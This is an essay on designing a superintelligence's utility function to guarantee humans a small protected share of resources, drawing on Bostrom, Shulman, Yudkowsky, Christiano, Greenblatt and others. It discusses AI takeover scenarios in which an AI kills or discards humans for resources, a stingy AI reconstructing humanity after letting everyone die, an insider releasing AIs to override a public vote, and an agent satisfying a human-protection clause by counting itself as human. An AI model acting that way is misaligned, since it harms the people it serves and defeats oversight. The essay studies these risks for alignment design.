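# Designing an AI Utility Function That Protects Humans While Leaving Most Future Resources to Other Ends

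## The design problem: protecting humans without giving them most of the future

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent that follows it prefers the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Economists use utility functions to describe rational choice, and AI theorists have borrowed them to describe how a superintelligent machine, one far better than any human at almost every mental task, might act. The design problem is to find a utility function that would lead such a machine to give humans good and secure lives while putting most of the universe's resources to other uses, such as the welfare of digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience).

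The problem arises from a scenario that researchers call the intelligence explosion. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) describes a version in which cheap machines replace almost all human labour, including research, and early superintelligent systems quickly build better ones. Other technologies then advance faster too, and self-replicating spacecraft make distant stars reachable.

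The machine will probably keep whatever goal it has at that point. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why with the example of an AI that maximises paperclips. If something prompts it to ask whether saving ecosystems would be a better goal, it will judge "better" by the number of paperclips, and so will nearly always keep its old goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy paperclips unless the first one rewrites its goal, and leaves some room for the possibility that objective moral truths would change this conclusion. Still, a designer who leaves humans out of the utility function can hardly count on the machine to add them later.

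### Expected utility and the shape of value

A plan's expected utility is calculated by multiplying the number assigned to each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, then adding the results. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it is to reach a very good future, lists the conditions under which preferences take this form: the agent can compare any two options, its rankings never run in a circle, they do not jump when probabilities shift slightly, and mixing the same third possibility into both sides of a choice does not reverse it. The numbers have no natural unit, so doubling all of them leaves the agent's choices unchanged. The preferences of a human and those of a digital mind therefore have no common scale unless the designer supplies one.

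How value grows with resources matters a great deal. Let V be the value of devoting a share R of all reachable resources to some end. Value is linear if doubling the resources doubles the value, as in V = R. It is concave if each added unit of resources increases value by less than the last, as in V = √R, where doubling the value takes four times the resources. It is bounded if it cannot exceed a fixed ceiling, as in V = R/(R + 0.01), which reaches half its ceiling of 1 with one per cent of all reachable resources.

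Suppose an agent must choose between two plans. One secures half of all reachable resources for certain. The other has a 60% chance of securing everything and a 40% chance of securing nothing.

| Value | Expected utility of the certain half | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, V = R | 0.50 | 0.60 | Gamble |
| Concave, V = √R | 0.71 | 0.60 | Certain half |
| Bounded, V = R/(R + 0.01) | 0.98 | 0.59 | Certain half |

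Many concave functions flatten faster than a square root. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on cooperation between rivals, uses the logarithm, on which a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as a rise from $100 million to $200 million. Forethought points out that a bounded function can still be linear in practice if its ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe may hold vast numbers of alien civilisations, in which case everything ours could add would cover only a tiny stretch of the curve, and a tiny stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight.

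### Why anyone would leave most of it to other ends

Human wants seem to level off, at least for material goods. Bostrom remarks in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of far more modest means. The total welfare the universe could hold does not level off in the same way. Bostrom supposes that an average star could sustain about 10¹⁰ biological humans. He also cites estimates of 10⁴² operations per second for a computer built around a star and 10¹⁷ for a human brain, which works out to 10²⁵ simulated minds, or a million billion for each biological human.

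But the levelling-off is an assumption, and much depends on it. Bostrom himself doubts that it would survive advanced technology, since people could spend resources on longer lives and larger minds, whose benefits need not fall off sharply at any point. Someone who wants a billion subjective years of ever-growing mental powers may well value resources almost linearly.

If the assumption does hold, a small share of resources can provide most of the benefit. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its income would give everyone on Earth an excellent life. Raising the state's contribution from nothing to 0.1% would matter much more than raising it from 0.1% to 10%. They call the corresponding aim epsilon-magnanimity, after the mathematician's symbol for a tiny quantity. Under this aim, values that a small amount of resources can satisfy should get that amount if nobody opposes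 them for any reason other than the resources they would use. One of their reasons is moral uncertainty, since an actor who thinks such a claim might be valid can honour it by giving up very little.

The concern is with weaker claims in general, and humans are only one possible claimant, so the same reasoning counts against a future in which humans take everything. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom warns that focusing exclusively on the welfare of humans and other terrestrial beings may be "objectionable and unwise", and compares it to the selfishness of a person who pursues only their own interests.

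All this supposes that digital minds are possible. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 50% chance that someone will have created one by 2050. Assuming a first digital mind by 2040, the experts expected digital minds' collective capacity for welfare to match that of a billion humans within five years. The sample probably leans towards people who already took the subject seriously, as Caviola and Saad say, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

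### Super-beneficiaries

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. He described a "utility monster" that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. Utilitarianism seems to require that everyone else be sacrificed to it. The philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times more worth living than the best human life, but noted that large numbers of people could have the same effect, since a population can in principle be extremely large.

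In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) replaced Nozick's term, which they considered pejorative, with "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human can. They describe nine routes to such beings, five of which matter most here.

- Copying is fast and cheap. A population of software minds can grow until hardware runs out, and a deleted mind can have a fully formed replacement at once, where a human takes nine months to produce a baby.
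- Digital minds need no food, housing or medicine. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1.
- Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Running twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, at least at first. The saving per unit is therefore small, but a single mind can go on absorbing resources at almost full benefit long after a human would have run out of uses for them.
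- Evolution may have made our pains stronger than our pleasures, because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal is worth nearly as much. An engineered mind could have pleasures as intense as the worst torments, and perhaps far beyond them.
- If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a designer could build minds that want very little, for example that the universe contain at least fourteen stars.

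The case is fairly robust because different routes suit different theories of well-being. Someone who rejects the fourteen-stars mind as absurd, as many philosophers would, still has to deal with copies of ordinary minds that take few resources to make.

The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed gave a median estimate that minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would supply 7.5% of all digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind. The most common answer was zero. Some sceptics saw no commercial reason to build such minds, some expected welfare to grow more slowly than computing power, and others doubted that "1,000 times a human's welfare" means anything. Those who disagreed pointed to faster hardware, and to people who might build such minds because they want more welfare in the world. Ten years is a short horizon for the present problem, because a long-run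 optimiser would have billions of years to build such minds. Such an optimiser picks actions by their total effect over the whole future, with little or no discount for delay.

What would a machine that simply maximised total welfare do with humans? Suppose a unit of resources yields 1 unit of welfare when it supports humans and 120 when it supports digital minds, and let x be the human share, the fraction of all reachable resources that serves humans' own purposes. Total welfare is then

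x + 120(1 − x) = 120 − 119x,

which is highest at x = 0. The 120 is not doing the work. Put 1.01 in its place and the best x is still zero, so long as humans never yield more per unit than the alternative. Shulman and Bostrom state the conclusion without softening it: on a simple utilitarian view we ought to hand over everything and let humanity perish, unless we are still useful for something.

Humans' share of resources is under pressure even if we reject utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income, a common proposal for people who lose their jobs to AI. If digital minds have an equal claim to it and can multiply at will, equal payments fall below what a human needs to live. Under one person, one vote, humans could likewise be outvoted once digital minds are the overwhelming majority. Preventing these outcomes requires either special privileges for humans or limits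 on digital reproduction, and both need a defence.

### Two compromises

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to do whatever is morally right, and supposed that this means maximising pleasure minus suffering. The AI might then convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not an efficient arrangement, so we would probably all die. Bostrom proposed converting everything except "a small preserve, say the Milky Way". Humans and other animals could flourish there for billions of years and perhaps develop into something greater, while a hundred billion other galaxies became hedonium. He admitted that anyone who prefers this does not give morality absolute priority, but thought the choice consistent with giving it great weight.

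Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, denied that. The choice affects only what happens inside the Milky Way, he argued, so the hedonium elsewhere is irrelevant to judging it. Inside the Milky Way the compromise might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings in place of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, which by the AI's own standard would dwarf every wrong ever committed on Earth. Pointing out that the loss is tiny as a fraction of the whole looks to him like excusing a murder on the ground that seven billion other people are still alive. (He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve all the same. His complaint is about calling it moral.)

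If value is linear, this objection seems correct, because each galaxy counts separately and a good use of one does not make up for a worse use of another. A defence therefore needs a different argument. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader offered several. The first was that the universe might be infinite, in which case adding a finite amount of good changes nothing. Another reader rightly replied that this would make every finite action pointless. The first reader also appealed to lasting moral uncertainty, and to a bargain in which people are more likely to build the AI well if they get to keep some of the result. Häggström's objection does not defeat those two arguments, because neither relies on the fraction being small.

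Shulman and Bostrom later gave the compromise numbers. They compare three policies:

- A: 100% of resources to humans
- B: 100% to super-beneficiaries
- C: 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans

To a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human point of view, they suggest, C may be at least 90% as good as A, because digital minds would make the world so rich that even a ten-thousandth of its wealth would be an enormous fortune.

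This leaves a lot of room for agreement. Suppose each side values its favourite policy at 1 and, for simplicity, the other side's favourite at 0. If the two sides fought for everything and humans had probability p of winning, fighting would be worth p to humans and 1 − p to the utilitarian. Policy C is worth 0.9 to humans and 0.9999 to the utilitarian, so both sides do better with C whenever p is between 0.01% and 90%. That range covers almost every case in which the outcome is in doubt.

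The 99.99% estimate follows from assuming that value is linear, and the 90% estimate is a guess about how quickly human value flattens. Someone who wanted as many human descendants as possible, and valued them linearly, would rate C at 0.01%. The two compromises also differ in size far more than they seem to. Forethought estimates that our civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies, so one galaxy is 0.000000005% of the total, while 0.01% would be two million galaxies.

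Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is making such a deal last. It looks attractive before anyone knows who will hold power, but much less attractive to the stronger side afterwards. They suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the deal, then ask whether it is acceptable to engineer a mind's consent in advance. Doing this to a human child would trouble most people. They tentatively answer that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences and, since there is no natural default, might as well choose ones that lead to a good result.

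### Those who reject the compromise

Some people think the future should belong to humans and their descendants. Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, grants that it would be hard to justify defining moral value so that it requires biological humans, and argues from preference instead. She would not let anyone sterilise her family to make room for kinder, happier strangers, and she would choose a future in which our actual descendants spread over the planets, even if it were slower and held less total value. One commenter on her post proposed dividing the universe by distance, with ordinary human values getting everything within a billion light years and impartial values getting the rest. If the reachable region extends about ten billion light years, as another commenter thought, the human part would be roughly a thousandth of it by volume. A third reader rejected the trade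 because people with ordinary values do not want to risk everything they care about for someone else's small chance of utopia. This seems to be the better objection, because a share of any size does not by itself make people secure.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes the related argument that we have reason not to create beings with stronger claims than ours. This argument gains support from the view that morality is about benefiting people who exist and gives us no reason to create new ones. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of this view would also leave us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, a conclusion few accept. Weaker versions, which give existing people some extra weight, are compatible with reserving a share of future resources for them.

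At the other extreme are successionists, who think AI should replace humanity. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay written against them, quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton as saying that "we should not resist succession". Asked about human extinction, Sutton said that if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who hosts "Worthy Successor" symposia, puts the aim more gently. In a report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, he says AI developers should try to create an intelligence so wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. The successor would then decide whether humans keep anything. Häggström's argument for reserving nothing is probably the most serious one, though he was not recommending that conclusion.

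AI Frontiers rejects the compromise for a different reason. It calls utilitarian thinking inside AI companies an "insider threat". Under the 99.99% policy, it says, "AIs get the cosmos and humans get to live in a terrarium", and the offer shows what utilitarians would prioritize if they had to choose between human survival and a cosmos full of happy AIs. They may well have to, since nobody controls the outcome precisely enough to guarantee both. If the public voted to keep humans in charge of AI, a utilitarian who thought this locked in a worse future might release AIs able to overturn the decision. The essay cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because they think it would be fitter to survive.

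Parts of this argument are weak. Critch's figures are one person's estimates. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction, and a terrarium of two million galaxies would give humans a lot of room. Its preferred alternative, Eigenism, which weights concern for others by how closely connected they are to oneself, may not protect humans either. Shulman and Bostrom had already observed that people could become more closely connected to their AI assistants and colleagues than to strangers on the other side of the world.

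The point about risk is much harder to dismiss. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of achieving policy C, which leaves humans 0.01% of resources, and another has a 90.1% chance of achieving policy B, in which humans die out. A total utilitarian would pick the second plan, because it scores 0.901 and the first scores 0.9 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.8999. A promise of 0.01% therefore gives humans very little protection if the agent making it sees their share as a small loss, so protecting humans has to be part of what the agent values.

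### Three tests for a design

Policy C and the Milky Way preserve both describe outcomes. A utility function has to produce such an outcome through the choices of a very capable agent, including choices nobody foresaw. A workable utility function must pass three tests.

Humans need adequate expected utility, meaning a prospect that is good enough on average across the possible outcomes. The designer has to state what counts as good enough, because a prospect with a high average can still carry a large risk of disaster. A gamble with a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of lives ten times as good as today's has an expected value of five times today's level, but most people would refuse it.

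The design must also prevent others from taking humans' share of resources, or exploiting an agent's concern for humans, through threats, deception or trades that humans would reject if they understood them. Häggström's paperclip maximiser gave up its goal because a stronger AI threatened the one thing it cared about, and rivals could similarly coerce an agent that cares about humans by threatening them. Human consent is a weak safeguard. Bostrom and colleagues warn of a "super-persuader", a system able to talk almost anyone into almost any deal, and suggest that consent might count only when the human had a qualified AI adviser.

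Finally, the human share must stay small, so that most resources go to other ends. This is easy to achieve alone but harder to combine with protecting humans. A total-welfare maximiser keeps the human share at zero, which leaves no humans to protect. A function that puts human safety above everything else devotes too much to humans, because it can always use another galaxy to make a remote danger slightly less likely.

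## Setting the requirement: how much, for whom and how securely

"Adequate" means little without numbers. The designer has to decide how much humans should get, which beings count as human, and how certain the agent must make it that they get their share. The designer can use physics to help set the amount, by estimating the resources needed to keep people alive.

### What humans cost

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use these figures in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*. The Sun puts out roughly 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the energy everyone needs from food equals about two parts in a million billion of its output. Earth catches one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, about 200,000 times what our bodies use.

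The resources needed depend on what "looking after humans" means. Survival requires little more than food energy. Present comfort requires something like today's economy, or a much better version of it. Open-ended flourishing means people can keep growing in number, lifespan or mental power for as long as they like. Forethought estimates that the 20 billion galaxies within our reach contain about 10²² stars, which gives a rough total to compare these needs against.

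| What humans get | What it takes | Share of reachable resources |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy for eight billion people | 800 gigawatts | 2 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| Today's world energy use | About 20 terawatts | 5 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output | 4.5 × 10⁻³² |
| The whole solar system | One star | 10⁻²² |
| The Milky Way | One galaxy | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Open-ended flourishing | No fixed amount | Up to 1 |

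The solar system would have enough resources for what Forethought calls common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people live at any time on an Earth restored to a natural paradise, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody.

These figures leave out time, which probably matters more than energy. An agent trying to expand quickly would start with Earth, boiling the oceans to cool its computers and turning rock into spacecraft. Leaving Earth alone would delay its expansion, and during the delay the expansion of the universe would carry galaxies permanently out of reach. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year. He estimates that preserving Earth would mean giving up less than a billionth of long-run resources. Keeping physical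 humans alive in shelters would take less, and keeping them only as uploads (people whose scanned brains run as software) perhaps a trillionth.

A billionth of 20 billion galaxies is 20 galaxies. The resources given up are therefore a tiny fraction of the total but an enormous absolute amount, and a lot depends on whether the agent responds to the fraction or the absolute amount.

### Whether an agent would pay so little

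Even if humans need only a tiny share of available resources, a superintelligence may not leave them that share unless it is designed to. Some technology enthusiasts argue that the solar system is so large that AIs would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky (2024) disagrees in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He compares the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to $77 of the roughly $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a businessman who does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. An agent that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would do slightly worse at everything else if it left a gap for Earth, and the size of the Sun gives it no reason to accept that loss. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that sugar is cheap, but almost nobody keeps the nearest anthill supplied with it.

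Trade does not obviously solve the problem. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But this result depends on the assumption that both countries continue to exist. Yudkowsky notes that after cars arrived, the work of many horses was no longer worth the cost of their hay. Humans could buy their sunlight only if they produced more with it, by the AI's standards, than the AI could produce with it directly.

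Soares had made a similar case in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. With so little to gain, even a very slight preference for keeping humans alive would be enough for it to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Christiano saw no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would care less than this. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, whereas Soares seemed to him to imply 99%.

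Soares argued in the post that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals. In reply to Christiano, he admitted he had not thought much about the question. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but if the AI then replaced us with an optimised imitation, he did not count that as survival.

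Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how often accidental concern would keep actual humans alive, but they agree that an agent with no concern for humans, and no outside reason to act as if it had any, would not keep them alive. Yudkowsky calls the AI's caring about humanity a "key step" in any argument that humans survive, and Christiano's objection depends mostly on the AI caring at least slightly. So the utility function has to contain some concern for humans, however few resources their survival requires.

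It is harder to say how much concern for humans the agent needs. A reader of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. Similarly, an agent that values a preserved Earth less than one more galaxy may take the galaxy, even if it already has billions. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant enough to give up a billionth of one's resources, and that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth for an extra galaxy. That is probably true of people, but Greenblatt accepts that an agent that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare us, and a simple welfare-maximiser is close to being such an agent.

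Protecting humans can also come to require more resources. Christiano thought war between AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover, because an AI that moves a few days faster than its rivals might win a much larger share of the universe. Greenblatt adds that an impatient agent would lose a lot by its own standards from even a month's delay, and that an agent might never get round to its lowest priorities. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of all resources for humans would protect them in peaceful conditions, but not if their survival came to require a millionth.

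### A comfortable sliver

Suppose the agent does provide for humans, and they live well on a tiny share of the universe. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov thinks current AI development will likely lead to something like this. He expects humans to have a good quality of life because a mature superintelligence would have no use for them and so no reason to treat them badly, unlike people who profit from keeping farm animals in bad conditions. Once it had decided to keep humans, treating them well would take few extra resources.

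Nesov nevertheless counts this as a permanent loss. A given amount of matter can support only so much computation, so people confined to a sliver could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge. In the distant future, when the stars have burned out and black holes are evaporating, the sliver would also run out sooner than a larger share, which would limit how long people and their civilisations could last. Humans would have no say over anything outside it. Nesov would rather postpone the intelligence explosion. He argues that humanity might get far more of the universe by waiting a thousand years, and that most of the dangers it would face in the meantime are of its own making.

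The limit on lifespans is real but very distant. The Sun will radiate about 10⁴⁴ joules over its whole life. If an agent could store all of that energy, it could feed eight billion people for about 5 × 10²⁴ years, hundreds of trillions of times the present age of the universe. People who want to remain roughly human may not mind having no more than that. Those who want to become minds the size of a star would use up the energy far sooner, so Nesov's complaint applies most strongly to them.

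Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. The options ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, as they explain in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an article for CUSP, a research centre on sustainable prosperity. Fewer than a quarter chose $100 billion, and most thought $10 million or less would be enough.

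An income equal to the return on $10 million would be easy to provide for everyone. At a 5% return, each person would receive $500,000 a year. Paying this to eight billion people would take about 35 times today's world output. If energy use rose in proportion, it would reach about 700 terawatts, or 0.4% of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

Some economists objected that American surveys from 1975 to 1991 show human wants to be insatiable. Bain and Bongiorno, in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, examined the full data from 11,865 people and argued that the earlier conclusion came from highly selective parts of it. The 33-country survey does not resolve Bostrom's doubt about advanced technology, though, because ten million dollars cannot currently buy a thousand extra years of life. Many respondents might have named a larger sum if it could.

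Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives examples of selfish wants that never level off. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible, or collect galaxies for their own sake. Others might want more galaxy-sized artworks than their rivals have, and no amount of resources could satisfy two such people at once. Forethought also estimates that today's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth without touching the principal, and that they give away about $50 billion. If their own wants were largely satisfied, we might expect them to give more, although some may be saving the money to give later.

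A similar disagreement appears in the comments on Soares's post, where one reader thought most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares suspected that people would change their minds if they thought about it for longer. The survey supports the reader on what people want now but cannot show what they would want after long reflection.

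A designer can reasonably aim to satisfy the wants that level off. No small share could satisfy the others, so meeting them would conflict with leaving most resources to other ends. The complaint about having no say needs a separate answer, because it is only partly about quantity. Letting people govern their own small share takes almost nothing more from other ends, whereas giving them power over the rest would take a great deal. A requirement that guarantees self-government within the human share may still leave Nesov dissatisfied.

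### Why a good average is not enough

Suppose human utility runs from 0 for extinction to about 1 for having everything, and is nearly satiated at 0.1% of resources, as with V = R/(R + 0.00001), where R is the human share. A certain 0.1% of resources then has a utility of about 0.99, while a 0.1% chance of getting all of them and a 99.9% chance of extinction has an expected utility of about 0.001.

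| Human utility | Certain 0.1% | 0.1% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly satiated, V = R/(R + 0.00001) | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Linear, V = R | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If human utility is nearly satiated, the guaranteed share is almost a thousand times better. If utility is linear, the two options are equally good, so a designer who requires only a given level of expected utility has no reason to reject the one that makes extinction nearly certain.

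Satiation rules out the long shot but still allows some gambles. A plan that carries a 0.9% chance of extinction and otherwise gives humans everything scores 0.991, just above the certain share's 0.990. An agent required to keep human expected utility at 0.99 or above could choose that plan, though many people would find the risk far too high when the certain share is already close to ideal.

Uncertainty about the shape of the curve makes things worse. Forethought considers someone who splits their confidence equally between three moral views. Two of them rate common-sense utopia at 0.8 of the best future we could achieve, and the third, on which value has no upper limit, rates it at 0.0001. The average is about 0.533, so this person should be willing to swap a guaranteed utopia for a 54% chance of the best future and a 46% chance of extinction. Forethought stresses that this result depends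 on an arbitrary choice about how to put the three views on one scale. When it compares a cautious plan with a riskier, more ambitious one, some ways of setting the scale favour the cautious plan and another favours the ambitious one. If a designer relies on the average alone, this arbitrary choice will determine how much danger people face.

The remedy is to add a limit on risk. As well as a target for average utility, the designer sets a minimum level of welfare and a maximum probability, ε, that a person falls below it. This limit has to apply to each person separately, since an average across people would let the agent give nine-tenths of them everything, abandon the rest and still score 0.9.

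As well as a limit on the risk to each person, humanity as a whole needs its own limit, probably a stricter one. A 0.1% risk for each person could mean that one person in a thousand is certain to lose out, or that there is one chance in a thousand that everyone does. Most of us would think the second much worse, because it would end humanity.

Both limits should cover the whole future, not just each year or century. With a one-in-a-million risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, is about 0.005%. But ε has to be small and positive, because setting it to zero would bring back the agent that uses galaxy after galaxy to guard against ever more remote dangers.

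### Who counts as human

An agent that must provide for humans using as few resources as possible will look for the least resource-intensive thing that qualifies as a human. On Greenblatt's figures, keeping people as uploads might take a thousandth of the resources needed to preserve Earth. In the comments on Greenblatt's post, Nesov described an option that would take even less. A sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and restart humanity when it was more convenient, using genetic data and internet archives, with AIs at first pretending to be the rest of society. Nesov acknowledged that this would kill everyone now alive, but thought it would preserve the future of humanity.

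That conclusion follows from Nesov's definition of the future of humanity as whatever minds and developments grow out of present civilisation. It need not include biological humans, or even minds of human level, though it excludes alien AIs unless humanity's own future would endorse them on reflection. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), suggesting that superintelligent AI, as our "worthy descendants", might itself be humanity, or at least much of what is worth preserving in it. This may be right as a view about what matters, but it would be disastrous as a clause in a utility function, because the agent could count itself as human and meet the requirement by looking after itself.

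Greenblatt's definition of death is more useful here. He counts it as death if an AI uploads people who would object on reflection, or turns someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent. He does not count uploading that the person accepts, or extinction that happens because people freely choose to stop existing or to become something very inhuman. Under this definition, people can change as much as they like, but the agent cannot change them to save resources.

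People disagree about whether an upload or a reconstruction would still be them. One of Nesov's readers said they cared about the continuation of their own first-person experience, and that a reconstructed version with similar memories would be more like a twin brother. Nesov was more hopeful that a reconstruction would be the same person if enough information survived. It is hard to imagine an experiment that would settle this, since the copy would remember being the original either way. The safest course is to let each person decide for themselves and keep enough resources in reserve for those who refuse.

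Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or just another instance of the same one. If every copy has a full claim, one person in a population of eight billion could make eight billion copies of themselves and end up with half of everything meant for humans. For voting, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person who makes duplicates might have to share their own vote with them. The same rule would work for resources, with the person and all their copies together holding one eight-billionth of the human share.

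The requirement to protect a share for humans cannot depend on humans mattering more than machines. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of or how they came to exist. If so, an AI that exactly matches an upload matters as much as the upload. They defend a protected human share as a compromise, and point out that we already protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as elderly people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

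A workable definition could therefore be historical, giving an equal claim to everyone alive on a stated date. They would keep that claim if they became uploads, share it with any copies, and pass it on to their descendants. Population growth would reduce each person's share without increasing the total. The definition is somewhat arbitrary, but an agent would find it much harder to reinterpret than a word like "humanity".

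### What a fixed definition of flourishing would get wrong

Philosophers usually distinguish three accounts of well-being. Hedonists say it is pleasant experience, preference theorists say it is getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists say that things such as knowledge and friendship make a life better in themselves. For now, the practical implications of these accounts are mostly the same, because health, money and education help on all three.

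Small differences between views of what makes a life good could lead to very different outcomes if a powerful optimiser acted on them. Forethought compares moral views to people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but not after a hundred miles. A life designed for maximum pleasure might become featureless bliss with hardly any wants. Someone who values friendship or achievement would think almost everything had gone wrong, even though the person living that life would never complain.

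Leaving one thing out of the definition can ruin the outcome. Forethought suggests that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so that a very low score on one makes the whole product low. Suppose there are five factors, such as happiness, freedom, friendship, knowledge and variety. A life that scores 0.9 on each is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the designer forgets variety, and the agent pushes the other four to 1 while letting variety fall to 0.01, the value drops to 0.01, although the average score is still 0.80.

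In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a related danger. People who want to preserve nature would probably also want to change it, for example by at least anaesthetising animals that are being eaten alive by larvae. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change us too, and they doubt we would like the results.

A definition of a good life that is accurate today could later lock people into outdated values. For most of history, people lived in societies that accepted slavery or the subjugation of women, often without seeing anything wrong. If someone in one of those societies had permanently fixed an agent's definition of a good life, the agent would still be enforcing it. Forethought gives the same warning about early twenty-first-century values, but also warns that values could drift into worthlessness if nothing held them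 in place.

One common proposal is to give people what they would want after long, well-informed reflection. But many people might not want to live by what a wiser version of themselves concluded. Forethought suspects that most would reject the idea of such reflection, expect it to change little, or see their idealised self as an undesirable alien, and that they would be hard to persuade otherwise.

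It seems better for the designer to guarantee only the things that matter on nearly every account of well-being, such as health, safety, freedom and resources, and let people work out the rest for themselves. This approach depends on protecting people from manipulation, because a clever adviser may talk them into something they would have refused if they were thinking clearly. People may also choose badly on their own, but they can correct their own bad choices more easily than they could correct a mistake in a superintelligence's goal.

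A requirement might give the eight billion people alive on a stated date equal claims to one galaxy, or about twelve stars each. It might hold each person's risk of losing the guaranteed minimum below 0.1% over the whole future, and humanity's risk of losing everything below 0.01%. Nobody's body or mind could change without their informed consent, and people could revise their idea of a good life whenever they liked. The galaxy is easy to justify, since it leaves 99.999999995% of resources for other ends. The two risk limits are harder to choose, because nobody knows how low a superintelligent agent could push these risks, and a limit it cannot meet doesn't specify what it should do instead.

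## Adding human welfare to other value: why curvature decides the share

A requirement specifies what humans must get, but the agent still needs a single number for every outcome, so the designer has to combine human welfare with everything else that has value. The simplest method, adding them up, leaves humans with nothing whenever digital minds use resources more efficiently, even by only 1%. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, argues that almost none of the more sophisticated existing theories of value do better, and proposes a new one.

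Hong, a philosopher at Hong Kong University, assumes for the argument that only well-being has value and that what we ought to do depends only on how good the consequences are. People who believe in rights, or in values other than well-being, may already have reasons to keep humanity around, and Hong wants a reason that also works for people who believe in neither. These assumptions suit our problem because a utility function also judges actions by their outcomes. Hong also assumes that AI systems can have well-being and that we know how much they have, which makes it harder to argue for keeping humans.

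### Why most theories accept replacement

Suppose the resources that sustain one happy human could instead sustain ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much well-being. Under Hong's principle of Beneficent Replacement, replacing one happy human with ten such beings always makes a population better. In a universe that supports just 100 humans, repeating this replacement 100 times leaves 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans. If every step is an improvement, and if "better than" carries over from one step to the next, the world without humans is the best in the series.

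Anyone who rejects that ending has to reject the principle, which most theories of value imply. In the table, a human's well-being is 1 and a super-beneficiary's is 100.

| Theory | 100 humans | After one replacement | After all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 100 | 1,099 | 100,000 |
| Average well-being | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
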